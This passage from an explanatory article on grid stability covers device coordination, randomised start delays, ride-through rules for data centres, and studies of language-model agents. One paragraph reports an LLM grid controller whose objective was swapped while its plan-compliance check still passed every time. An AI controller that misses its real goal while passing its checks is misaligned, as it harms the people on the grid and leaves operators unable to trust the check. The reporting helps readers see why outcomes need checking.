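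The village is a deliberately severe test, with identical, oversized heat pumps and programs that all knew the week's prices in advance. But varying the heat pumps lowered the peak by only 1% to 3%. Hein and colleagues cite a Dutch study of more than 1,200 public charging points, in which minimising costs raised peak demand by up to 16%, a much smaller increase than in the village.

The village's programs were simple optimisers that did not learn. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) tested agents that adjust to experience. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded power in 100 rounds of an auction. A utility also bought power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sold it at 20. The equilibrium price was 15 cents. When simple learning programs did the bidding, the price settled at about 16.5 cents after about 40 rounds. When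 the language model GPT-5-mini played every trader, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end.

Each language-model seller could see its last ten bids and rewards, and successful sales led it to ask for slightly more. Buyers kept accepting, even at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, because the utility charged 20. Their gain fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2, while the amount traded stayed high. Unlike the simpler programs, the language models traded successfully from the first round. The utility's price would have capped the increase at 20 cents, so money shifted steadily from buyers to sellers, but prices could not rise without limit. The experiment used one small model for both buyers and sellers and set no limits on the power lines.

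A language model can instead act as the coordinator. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) describes a controller using Llama 3.3 that asks 40 simulated households to cut their demand when a line is overloaded. Each household may refuse. Replacing the controller's real objective with a different one made the voltage shortfall 2.68 times as large. An automatic check that the controller was following its declared type of plan still passed every time, so the effect on the line needs to be checked as well.

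Hein and colleagues show independent optimisers overloading a transformer, and Lotfi and colleagues show independent learning agents pushing up a price. Neither study tests whether learning agents would overload a line.

### Keeping devices out of step

Germany's staggered thresholds worked in theory because the devices no longer all disconnected at the same frequency. They treat owners unequally, since a solar system that cuts off at 50.25 Hz will lose more output over the years than one that cuts off at 51 Hz. The difference is tiny if the frequency rarely reaches 50.25 Hz.

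Randomised delays spread out devices that would otherwise start together, but they lower the peak load only if the start times are spread over a longer period than each device runs. Suppose the 1,000 chargers each need an hour. If they start at random times over ten minutes, the load rises more gently but still reaches 7 megawatts. If they start at random times over two hours, at most about half run at once, and the load peaks at around 3.5 megawatts. A fixed delay does not spread the load, because devices that all wait 30 seconds reconnect together. The German ordinance required a delay of at least 30 seconds before reconnection, but combined it with different thresholds.

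An owner who ignores the random delay and charges at the cheapest moment saves money, as long as most others obey it. Grid companies would therefore need to make the delay a condition of connection or pay people to accept it.

Ride-through rules require equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. The longest voltage dip in Virginia in 2024 lasted 66 thousandths of a second. Many data centres have batteries that can cover such a dip and then return the load to the grid automatically, so a rule could limit how readily they switch to backup power for hours at a time. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Data centres still have no mandatory standard, though NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) says that NERC "must act now". In July 2026, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable rules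 for data centres by the end of the year, but PJM expects ride-through requirements only in 2027.

Limits on how fast demand and output can change give the rest of the grid time to adjust. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers specify how fast they may reconnect. At 50 megawatts a minute, for example, the 1,260 megawatts that disconnected at the third dip would take about 25 minutes to return. The Iberian panel wants generators to smooth out rapid changes in output. Some Spanish plants had no such limit, and their output could change almost instantly.

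All these rules depend on equipment having the settings its owner says it has. The Iberian panel recommends checking protection settings and investigating every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, to find faulty settings before a blackout occurs.

Staggering devices also does not add capacity. When Hein and colleagues gave 90% of the village an electric car, with no heat pumps or solar panels, random start times still loaded the transformer to 152%. Only the controller that minimised the peak kept the load well below the limit, by deciding when each household could charge. This raises the question of how to divide scarce capacity fairly among people who all want it at once.
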